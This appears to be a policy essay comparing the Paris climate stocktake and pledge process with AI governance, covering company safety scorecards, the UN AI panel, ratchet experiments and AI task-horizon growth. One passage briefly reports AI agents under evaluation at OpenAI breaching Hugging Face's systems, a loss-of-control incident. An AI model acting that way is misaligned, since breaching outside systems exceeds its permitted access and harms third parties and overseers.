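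Ratings may still help people who put pressure on governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a similar index, which scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen examined internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information. This is evidence of an effect on campaigners, but it leaves open whether the companies changed. Ratings might also have an effect through the courts, since Ritz wants to use the tracker's fair-share tool to specify what states legally owe.

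### Twelve safety frameworks, judged by their wording

The most detailed scores for AI companies cover only their documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

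Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 51 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting commitments that others have already made.

The assessment weighted its four parts equally. The weakest was risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would know that a model had exceeded that level. Even the best passages in that part would earn only 28 percent. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the median for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside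 evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a thin document would score lower than its conduct deserves.

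The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4.

### How companies kept their White House promises

Wang and colleagues tried to score how 16 companies acted on eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered areas such as safety testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team then settled the rest.

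OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13, while the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Their next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. On individual indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company had met the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

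The study measures only conduct that companies disclosed. If the researchers found no public evidence, the company got a zero, even if it had done the work. This is a serious problem for the security scores, because companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But three companies disclosed enough to earn two of the three security points, so secrecy can't explain all the zeros.

The highest scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, partly because many didn't make images or audio and so met the promise without doing anything. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so such a company could add 13 percentage points to its overall score. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. For example, every company reported what its models can do, but companies also have a reason to do that as advertising.

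### The July 2026 index of nine companies

The newest broad index of company practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas. Overall grades are averages on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

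| Company | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

This index scores both what companies say and what they do. One area covers the tests companies have carried out, another includes their models' results on safety benchmarks, and a third grades the text of their safety frameworks. Companies can also earn credit for signing voluntary codes, answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that it is true.

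The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. The four companies still hold the top four places, so the ranking alone doesn't show that they weakened or dropped their promises.

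A newer index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It measures the models' behavior rather than company practice, so a company could score well while leaving its model weights poorly protected.

| Study | Words or conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Words | Published safety frameworks |
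| Wang and colleagues | Disclosed conduct | Companies' own publications |
| Future of Life Institute | Both | Public sources and a company survey |
| Artificial Analysis | Conduct of models | Test results |

The choice of what to score affects how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues score Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20 percent, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and testing, ranks Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

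### How many Seoul signatories have published a framework

At the last full count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

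The deadline for publishing a framework was February 2025, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none from Z.ai and was urging Mistral to publish one. Twelve is therefore the best-supported count of companies with a published framework in late 2026, although some of the others may have published since July.

Counting published frameworks is one of the easiest ways to score a pledge, but it doesn't measure their content. METR found that only nine of the 12 frameworks included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. Counting only frameworks with halting conditions, 40 percent of signatories had delivered, compared with the 60 percent that had published a framework.

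### How weights and missing data reverse a ranking

Stelling and colleagues gave each of their four parts a weight of 25 percent. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on them, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. The last number in each series is for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Suppose governance counted for only 10 percent and the other three parts for 30 percent each:

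- Anthropic: 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49 = 31.3
- OpenAI: 0.3 × (32 + 28 + 38) + 0.1 × 35 = 32.9

OpenAI would now be first. The order changes once the weight of governance falls below about 19 percent, and nobody can prove that the right weight is 25 percent rather than 19.

Missing data can have a larger effect. Suppose a scorer rates two companies on outside testing, security and incident reporting. Company A scores 70, 60 and 50. Company B scores 90 on testing and 60 on reporting but discloses nothing about security.

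| Treatment of the missing score | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 60 | 50 |
| Leave it out | 60 | 75 |

Company B deserves to be ahead if its security is worth more than 30 points, but the scorer doesn't know whether it is. Counting undisclosed results as zero punishes companies with legitimate reasons for secrecy, but leaving those results out rewards companies for hiding their worst ones.

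Climate Action Tracker can use a simpler rule in its global projections. Its *Global emissions and temperature* explains that it assumes business as usual for countries it lacks the resources to assess, because together they produce only a small share of emissions. AI scorers can't assume that the gaps in their data are small. In the July index, Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud had not, and since answering was itself an indicator, it could account for the whole difference.

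Scorers should therefore publish the ranking under several reasonable weightings and both treatments of missing data. If two companies keep changing places across these rankings, they belong in the same band.

### Designing a score for AI pledges

An official ranking of countries or companies would probably meet the same resistance as one in the Paris process, so outsiders will have to do most of the scoring. Outsiders have conflicts of interest too. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third in their study. They disclose this, but it would have been better for someone else to score G42.

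One solution is to separate the evidence from the grades. A common body could collect and check the facts, and several independent groups could then weigh them as they saw fit. Since every group would have the same facts, readers would know that any disagreement came from the groups' judgments. The Future of Life Institute does something similar by giving seven experts the same evidence, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed.

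Better evidence may soon be available in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Scorers could use the auditors' findings if companies have to publish them. Wang and colleagues suggest the simpler step of having companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it. A score should show whether each piece of evidence is a promise, a company's own claim or something an outsider has confirmed. For security, an auditor could examine the details in private and publish only whether the company met the required level.

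Companies also need a chance to correct mistakes. They could see the evidence about themselves two weeks before publication and send corrections, which the scorer would publish with its response. They should have no say in the grade. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company can object to a particular judgment instead of the whole ranking.

The hardest problem is that companies may write their pledges just to score well. Stelling and colleagues tell each company how to improve on every criterion, which helps companies that want better rules, but a company could also copy the recommended sentences and change nothing else. If scorers publish their criteria but wait until companies have reported before choosing which promises to check, companies can't know in advance which empty promises will go unchecked.

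Scorers should also rate pledges and delivery separately, and not average the two scores. If only the pledge counts, companies will promise too much, and if only delivery counts, they will promise what they already do. Two scores let readers distinguish a company that promises little and keeps its word from one that promises a lot and falls short. Scorers should also compare each new framework with the previous version and list every commitment the company has weakened or removed. Otherwise a company could avoid a poor delivery score by deleting a promise before anyone checks it.

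## Taking stock of collective progress

The official stocktake that governments agreed to in Paris assesses only the world's collective progress, though outside groups grade individual countries. At the end of the first stocktake, in 2023, governments said they were not on track to meet the agreement's goals and called for a move away from fossil fuels. Three years later, they could not agree to repeat that call. The UN now has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI that could take stock of collective progress in a similar way, but neither is responsible for checking whether anyone has kept their commitments.

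### From evidence to a decision in Dubai

The first stocktake ran from 2021 to 2023. The UN climate secretariat began by gathering evidence, including governments' pledges and reports, and the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Delegates and experts then discussed the evidence in meetings called the technical dialogue, and the co-facilitators who ran it wrote a synthesis report. Finally, governments negotiated a decision at COP28 in Dubai. The co-facilitators could publish their report without every government's consent, but the decision needed consensus.

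The text of that decision, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), contains these main findings on emissions:

- If governments fully carried out their pledges, the world would warm by 2.1 to 2.8 °C.
- The pledges would bring emissions in 2030 only 2 percent below their 2019 level, or 5.3 percent if countries also met the conditional parts.
- Keeping warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would take cuts of 43 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035.
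- Policies in place at the end of 2020 would lead to higher emissions than the pledges.
- Past carbon dioxide emissions had already used up about four fifths of the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C.

Governments acknowledged both an ambition gap and an implementation gap. They asked countries to strengthen their 2030 targets where necessary by the end of 2024, and encouraged them to submit new pledges that covered all greenhouse gases and were in line with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. They also called on countries to contribute to eight global efforts, including tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the rate at which energy efficiency improves, and "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems".

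*Global stocktake outcome adopted over North-South divide* (Bomzan and Raman, 2023) notes that no earlier decision under the climate convention or the Paris Agreement had included such a call on fossil fuels. Negotiators gave up some of its content to get it adopted. According to Down To Earth's *Language calling out production of fossil fuels is now missing*, an earlier draft listed actions that countries "could" take, including reducing both the production and consumption of fossil fuels. The final text called on countries to act, but no longer mentioned production. It also let each country contribute "in a nationally determined manner", and the next paragraph accepted a role for "transitional fuels", usually taken to mean natural gas.

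### What countries did with the findings

Few countries acted on the request to strengthen their 2030 targets. By PBL's count, only about 15 parties, all small emitters, updated theirs. The new pledges for 2035 would at best cut emissions by about 11 percent from 2019, far short of the 60 percent in the Dubai stocktake decision.

Governments have described the result more favorably. In a decision adopted at COP30 in Belém and printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), they noted that pledges had improved over time and were "informed by the outcome of the global stocktake". They did not say how many pledges had adopted any of the stocktake's goals. "Informed" is also a low bar, since a government can be informed by the outcome without changing anything in response.

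The official warming estimates also show no clear improvement after the stocktake. If governments kept their pledges in full, warming would reach 2.1 to 2.8 °C according to the Dubai decision, 2.3 to 2.5 °C according to the Belém decision and around 2.6 °C according to the Antalya draft. These estimates don't prove that the stocktake had no effect, because methods changed between them and the United States left the agreement.

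allAfrica (2026), carrying a report by the UN's own news service, credits the first stocktake with helping to spur the agreements on renewables, efficiency and fossil fuels. Those agreements were part of the stocktake's own outcome, however. A better test would be whether countries built more solar and wind power than they would have built anyway.

Timing is part of the problem. Kustova and colleagues point out that a five-yearly exercise based on past data can't respond quickly to what governments are planning. The finding on the implementation gap, for example, described policies from the end of 2020, but governments adopted it at the end of 2023, and it was supposed to influence pledges due in 2025.

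The follow-up was slow too. In Dubai, governments set up a dialogue on carrying out the stocktake's outcomes, but they did not agree on how to run it until Belém, two years later. The dialogue will meet once in 2026 and once in 2027, then end. It has to be "facilitative and non-prescriptive", and its summaries will go into the second stocktake.

### How the same phrase divided COP31

In Antalya, the Turkish and Australian presidency tried to collect the conference's main political messages in a single text, the "Antalya pact". *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and called for deep and rapid emission cuts, but did not recognize the need to transition away from fossil fuels. The draft also included a target of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35 percent by 2035, but dropped an earlier version's link between that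 target and the Dubai goals on renewables and efficiency.

The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft, and the conference closed on 22 November without it. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. Their account relies partly on unnamed sources and comes from an organization that campaigns for developing countries. They also say the EU and its allies wanted the text to include a voluntary "roadmap" for the transition that Brazil had started as host of COP30. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported this, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not. Fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

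Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though they found it weak on finance. Some of their negotiators objected to putting a voluntary initiative into a formal decision, and to sending signals that would hurt their economies. A roadmap would also have gone further than the Dubai call by addressing how the transition should happen, which probably made it harder to accept.

The Dubai decision still stands, so governments have not withdrawn the call. But the EU and its allies could not get it into even a non-binding text three years later, which is a poor sign for a process that relies on repeated pressure. The dispute also blocked statements that governments had accepted before. In Belém, they had formally acknowledged "that the Paris Agreement is working", but the Antalya draft, which repeated that sentence, was not adopted.

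Countries that wanted to go further did so outside the negotiations. Carbon Brief reports that around 80 countries signed up to the electricity target and that growing coalitions support roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels. According to Chatterjee and Kung, one developing-country negotiator asked the presidency to stop producing cover decisions.

### Why naming no country makes agreement easier

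Suppose ten countries together emit 100 tonnes too much. All ten can sign a text containing that figure, because each can believe that the other nine should make the cuts. If the text also listed Country A as responsible for 30 of those tonnes, Country A would probably refuse to sign, and under consensus rules its refusal could block the whole text.

The same feature makes the finding easy to ignore. An opposition politician in Country A can't use the 100-tonne figure to show that the government has failed unless someone first works out what the total implies for that country, and governments have left that work to outsiders such as Climate Action Tracker. Meanwhile, a minister can quote the figure in a speech about what the rest of the world should do.

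In the Dubai decision, governments did single out developed countries as a group, noting that they should have cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent between 1990 and 2020 and had not done so. But the decision named no individual country, and the 2020 deadline had already passed.

### The second stocktake and its missing science

The second stocktake ends at COP33 in November 2028, and governments already disagree about what it should achieve. Roychowdhury reports that developed countries want faster fossil-fuel phase-outs to keep any overshoot of 1.5 °C short and small, while developing countries want grants, technology and recognition of past inequities.

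Governments also disagree about when the scientific evidence should be ready. The IPCC's member governments decide when to publish the three main reports of its next assessment. In October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on the dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion.

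| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical stage ends in June 2028, so under all four options only the report on physical science would be ready in time. Under options 1 and 4, the reports on adaptation and emission cuts would arrive before the political decision in November, but after the experts had finished their discussions. Under option 3, governments would judge their collective progress without either report.

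*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resist a faster schedule, arguing that scientists need more time to work carefully and that rushing would make it harder for some countries to take part. This is a reasonable concern, since the IPCC only selected the authors in August 2025. But whatever the motive for delay, a report that arrives after the stocktake can't influence it. On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's budget for 2027 but again postponed the decision on dates.

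### What AI has to build on

The climate stocktake depends on an agreed goal, a common measure, an independent scientific body and a fixed date. AI governance has something like the scientific body and the fixed date, but it lacks an agreed goal and a common measure.

Governments have not agreed on a goal for AI comparable to a temperature limit. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analyzed 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN, and identified 157 distinct concepts of success, which it grouped into ten themes. Some of this variety reflects how many uses AI has, and more than half of the documents came from EU bodies. Even so, none of the ten themes could serve as a single target for measuring progress. AI also has no common unit comparable to a tonne of emissions, so nobody can calculate an ambition gap.

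Scientific assessment is further along. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers manage them. Its first two full editions came out in early 2025 and early 2026, shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the new UN panel.

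That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it must publish one report a year that synthesizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not examine the Trump–Xi understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN approval, and it will not set rules or enforce standards.

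AI governance appears to lack anything like a stocktake. In its first output, a preliminary report in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found dozens of governance instruments already in use, but concluded that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". It called the institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks "embryonic".

The panel has also named individual actors, which governments avoided doing in the climate stocktake. In September, it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that it had assessed how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached Hugging Face's systems. It could name both companies because it did not need governments' consent to publish. It also published within months of the incident, whereas a climate stocktake takes about two years.

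The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society took part. The Dialogue's official purpose is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and its co-chairs write a summary. The AI summits are even less structured. Each host sets the agenda, and no treaty or resolution fixes what a summit must assess or when the next one must take place.

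| Body | What it has to do | When | Checks past promises against conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarize research on general-purpose AI | Before recent summits | No |
| UN scientific panel | Summarize research on all non-military AI | Every year | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss cooperation and share practices | Every year, for up to two days | No |
| AI summits | Whatever the host and participants choose | No fixed interval | No |

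Outsiders have filled part of the gap. When the Seoul deadline passed in February 2025, a civil society tracker compared the sixteen original signatories' actions with their promises. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that, by this comparison, six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Paris summit that month was the natural occasion for governments to make the comparison themselves, since they had set the deadline to coincide with it.

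### Questions that need no common goal

An AI stocktake could still ask how many frontier models each type of safeguard covers. Governments would only have to agree on which models to count, such as every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations that a developer released or began using internally in the past year. Suppose there were 20 of them:

| Safeguard | Yes | No | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
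| Outsiders tested the model before its first use | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| An inspector confirmed that its weights are secure | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| The developer reports serious incidents within 15 days | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Outsiders tested between 60 and 80 percent of these models, depending on the four undisclosed cases. For security, the range is 25 to 85 percent, so the most urgent step would be to find out more about security. The table can't show how many models have all three safeguards. The number confirmed to have them could be anywhere from zero to five, so the stocktake should count them directly. It should also report results for the largest models separately.

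A second question is how many of the promises due during the year the parties kept, how many they broke, and how many nobody could judge. This measures the implementation gap and requires only the promises, not a shared goal. It favors cautious parties, but the coverage table would offset that advantage because it includes developers that promised nothing.

The results would also have to be comparable from year to year. If the stocktake raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, many models with weaker protections might drop out, and coverage would seem to improve. After such a change, it should publish results under both thresholds for a while, as UNEP did when it changed its benchmark.

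A global total would shield individual AI developers from scrutiny less than it shields governments in climate talks. The UN panel notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. If a stocktake reported that one of the five largest developers had refused outside testing, journalists would probably identify it within a day. The finding would be harder to ignore than a climate total, but developers and their governments would also have more reason to withhold the data.

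The panel is the most credible candidate to publish the totals, because its members come from every region and it already has to report every year. But its mandate is to synthesize research, not to inspect companies or demand records. National safety institutes know which models they have tested, and the OECD already collects answers from companies through the Hiroshima framework. The institutes and the OECD could supply the figures and mark which ones an outsider had confirmed. The panel could add up these figures under its current mandate, but it would probably need a new one to check individual promises.

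Governments could discuss the results at the Global Dialogue, but the panel should publish them first, without waiting for governments to agree on a political response. If the figures had to go into a negotiated text, a dispute over one phrase could block them, as it blocked the Antalya pact.

The next Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and will receive the panel's next annual report. Its co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities, and governments would agree more easily on a short list of coverage questions than on a goal. Later, during a review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. It could use that review to ask the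 panel to compare promises with conduct.

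## Raising pledges over time and giving failure a cost

A stocktake can show governments how far they are from their goal, but only they can raise their pledges. The Paris Agreement's process for raising pledges has now gone through two rounds. In the round due in 2020, most governments that submitted a new pledge strengthened it. In the round due in 2025, nearly all of them missed the deadline, and their combined pledges imply slower cuts than before. A government faces almost no consequences under the treaty for a late or weak pledge. Penalties could change that, but they also give governments and companies a reason to promise less.

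### The pledge rounds of 2020 and 2025

The rules for 2020 were ambiguous. Countries whose first pledge ran only to 2025, such as the United States, had to produce a new one, while those with a 2030 target had to "communicate or update" theirs. Carbon Brief's *Which countries met the UN's 2020 deadline to raise climate ambition* describes a legal dispute over whether a government could resubmit its old pledge. Two weeks before the deadline, countries responsible for less than a quarter of global emissions had submitted. Eventually 169 parties submitted a new or updated pledge, 32 of them after the end of 2021, according to the UNFCCC.

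Despite late submissions, this round of pledges raised ambition. UNFCCC's *2022 NDC Synthesis Report* (2022) found that 74 percent of the parties with new or updated pledges had strengthened them. BusinessLIVE's *Countries' pledges on global warming woefully inadequate, says non-profit* (2022) reports a World Resources Institute estimate that the pledges as of September 2022 would cut emissions by 5.5 Gt more than the first pledges. They would still leave 2030 emissions only 7 percent below the 2019 level.

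The next pledges were due in February 2025, and 95 percent of countries missed that date, Carbon Brief reports.

| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (deadline) | about 1 in 20 | – |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | about 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | about 69% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 71% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | – |

*Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* (2025), from the German climate research institute PIK, gives a different figure for September 2025 of 60 parties with 63 percent of emissions. That count includes pledges that governments had announced but not yet submitted, such as those of China and the EU.

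The delay left the UN secretariat with too few pledges to calculate a reliable global total before that year's climate conference in Belém. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) warned that nobody could draw wide-ranging global conclusions from 64 pledges. Governments that had waited to submit their pledges therefore had no reliable official total to use in setting their targets.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has calculated how much energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would change each year if governments kept their pledges from each round.

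| Pledges | Yearly change in emissions |
|---|---|
| First round, 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised 2030 targets, around the Glasgow conference of 2021 | about −1% |
| New round, mostly for 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% with conditional pledges |

Pledges became more ambitious in one round, then weakened. This is partly because the latest figures exclude the pledge that the United States abandoned. The rounds also cover different periods, and some countries that promised steep cuts by 2030 may find it hard to keep up that pace after that.

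Individual pledges look somewhat better. Hooijschuur and colleagues drew a straight line from each G20 member's 2030 target to its net-zero target and found that eight of 14 new pledges were on or below it. China and India would have to speed up their emissions cuts the most after 2035. Of the first 64 parties to submit new pledges, 89 percent set targets for their whole economy, up from 81 percent in their previous pledges. Nigeria replaced a target measured against forecast emissions with an absolute cut of 32.2 percent from its 2018 level.

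### Countries that went backwards

A government can weaken a pledge without changing its headline number. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* explains that Brazil's 2020 update kept its promise to cut emissions by 43 percent from 2005 to 2030 but used a higher estimate of 2005 emissions. If the estimate for the base year rises from 100 to 125 tonnes, a 43 percent cut allows 71 tonnes instead of 57. On 30 December 2020, the day before the deadline, Mexico similarly kept its percentages but raised its forecast of business-as-usual emissions, against which its cuts are measured. Climate Action Tracker concluded that Mexico had not complied with the rule that each pledge should go further than the last.

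Neither country faced a penalty. Down To Earth's *Latest Nationally Determined Contributions of 4 countries same or weaker* also lists Australia and Indonesia among the G20 members whose updates were no stronger than their earlier pledges. A country can follow a weak update with a stronger one, as Brazil did with its pledge for 2035, which requires significant cuts.

An AI agreement could close this loophole by requiring each party to restate its old pledge with the new data. Under such a rule, Brazil would have had to publish that its old target allowed 57 tonnes and its new one 71. A company that promised to test "all frontier models" and later narrowed its definition of that term would have to list the models that the old definition covered but the new one doesn't.

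### Why a rising minimum can lower contributions

Forbidding governments to weaken their pledges could backfire. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, found that such a rule did so in an experiment with 340 participants in groups of four.

Each game had five periods. In every period, each player received 100 units and decided how many to keep and how many to contribute to the group. The payoff for one period was:

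payoff = 4.4 × kept − 0.02 × kept² + the group's total contribution − 100

The squared term makes the last units a player keeps worth less than the first, so a player loses little by giving up a few. Beyond a contribution of 15, the player gives up more with each unit than the one unit it returns, so a selfish player gives 15. But each unit contributed returns one unit to each of the four players, so the group does best when everyone gives 90. Over five periods, a player earns 947.5 units if everyone gives 15 and 1,510 if everyone gives 90.

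Some groups could choose freely in every period. Under a "weak ratchet", no player could contribute less than in the period before. Under a "strong ratchet", each contribution had to be higher than the last. If all players were selfish and perfectly rational, neither rule would change the total. The table converts the published cooperation rates into units.

| Rule | Average contribution, first period | Average contribution, last period | Group total over five periods |
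|---|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 52 | 36 | 897 |
| Weak ratchet | 23 | 39 | 635 |
| Strong ratchet | 23 | 38 | 604 |

Contributions rose under both ratchets, as intended, and fell without one. But players under a ratchet started so low that their groups gave about 30 percent less in total than groups without one. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for the weak and strong ratchets did not differ significantly.

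The likely reason is that players fear being exploited. Suppose one player gives 60 in the first period and the other three give 15 each. Without a ratchet, the generous player can drop to 15 from the second period on. With a ratchet, she must keep giving at least 60, so she earns 149 units a period instead of 189.5, a loss of 162 over the remaining four periods. A cautious player avoids this risk by starting low.

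Players' behavior after a bad experience fits this explanation. Each group played five games in a row. Players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated less in the next, by 7 percentage points under the weak ratchet and 9 under the strong one. Without a ratchet, the drop was less than 1 point and not significant. The effect faded in later games, perhaps because most players had already become cautious.

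Companies can behave the same way. Gallier and Sturm cite a study by Amano and Ohashi of a Japanese rule that required televisions sold in a future year to be as efficient as the best one sold in a base year. Manufacturers held back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient models. If an AI regulator announced that this year's most thorough safety test would be next year's minimum for everyone, developers would have a similar reason not to run it.

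The experiment enforced its ratchet perfectly, and participants could not leave. Under the Paris Agreement, governments can repeat a pledge, miss it or leave, so an ambitious first pledge is less risky for them. For the same reason, they may also gain less from other governments' pledges.

### When a ban on lowering pledges helped

Two earlier experiments, by Dorsey and by Kurzban and colleagues, found the opposite. Players could change their pledges throughout each period, and only the final pledge counted as a contribution. Groups gave more when players could raise their pledges but not lower them. In the study by Kurzban and colleagues, this rule worked especially well when players saw only the lowest pledge in their group.

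Two differences between the games probably explain the result. First, a player could raise a pledge a little, wait to see whether the others followed, and stop if they didn't. Second, nothing carried over to the next period, so a generous pledge could not bind anyone for long. The ban therefore made each small offer believable without making it risky. In Gallier and Sturm's game, a player had to commit a large amount before learning what the others would do, and was then bound by it.

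Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested the effects of frequent commitments and ratcheting separately. Their 368 participants again had 100 units per round, but some made one decision each round and others made five smaller ones.

| Average contribution per round | One decision | Five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 31.5 | 59.5 |
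| Weak ratchet | 28.7 | 58.4 |

Splitting the decision nearly doubled contributions with or without a ratchet. The ratchet made no significant difference in this game, so the harm it did in the earlier game may depend on the details of the game. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, again found the ratchet harmful.

Small steps work because people respond more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. In groups with one decision per round and no ratchet, players who had given more than the rest cut their next contribution by 17.2 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. One round of unequal giving therefore does lasting damage to cooperation. With five small decisions per round, no player could fall far behind before the others had a chance to react.

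For AI, this suggests asking two rival developers for small, matched steps. Each could first let outsiders test one model for a week, then two models for two weeks if its rival had also allowed the first test. But the experiment divided one fixed budget into smaller decisions, so it gives less support for holding more reviews, each with a large new demand.

### How long an AI cycle should last

METR reported in November 2026 that the task horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, the growth over one pledge cycle is:

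growth = 2^(months in the cycle ÷ 3.6)

Suppose governments write a pledge when the best models can handle tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Cycle | Doublings | Growth | Task horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 25 hours |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 81 hours, or two working weeks |
| 2 years | 6.7 | about 100 times | 813 hours, or about five months of work |
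| 5 years | 16.7 | about 100,000 times | more than 400 years of work |

The last row simply extends the current trend for five years, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that can work ten times longer is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Even so, global emissions grow far more slowly. At their recent rate of 0.8 percent a year, they rise by about 4 percent over a five-year cycle, so a climate pledge still deals with roughly the same problem when it expires.

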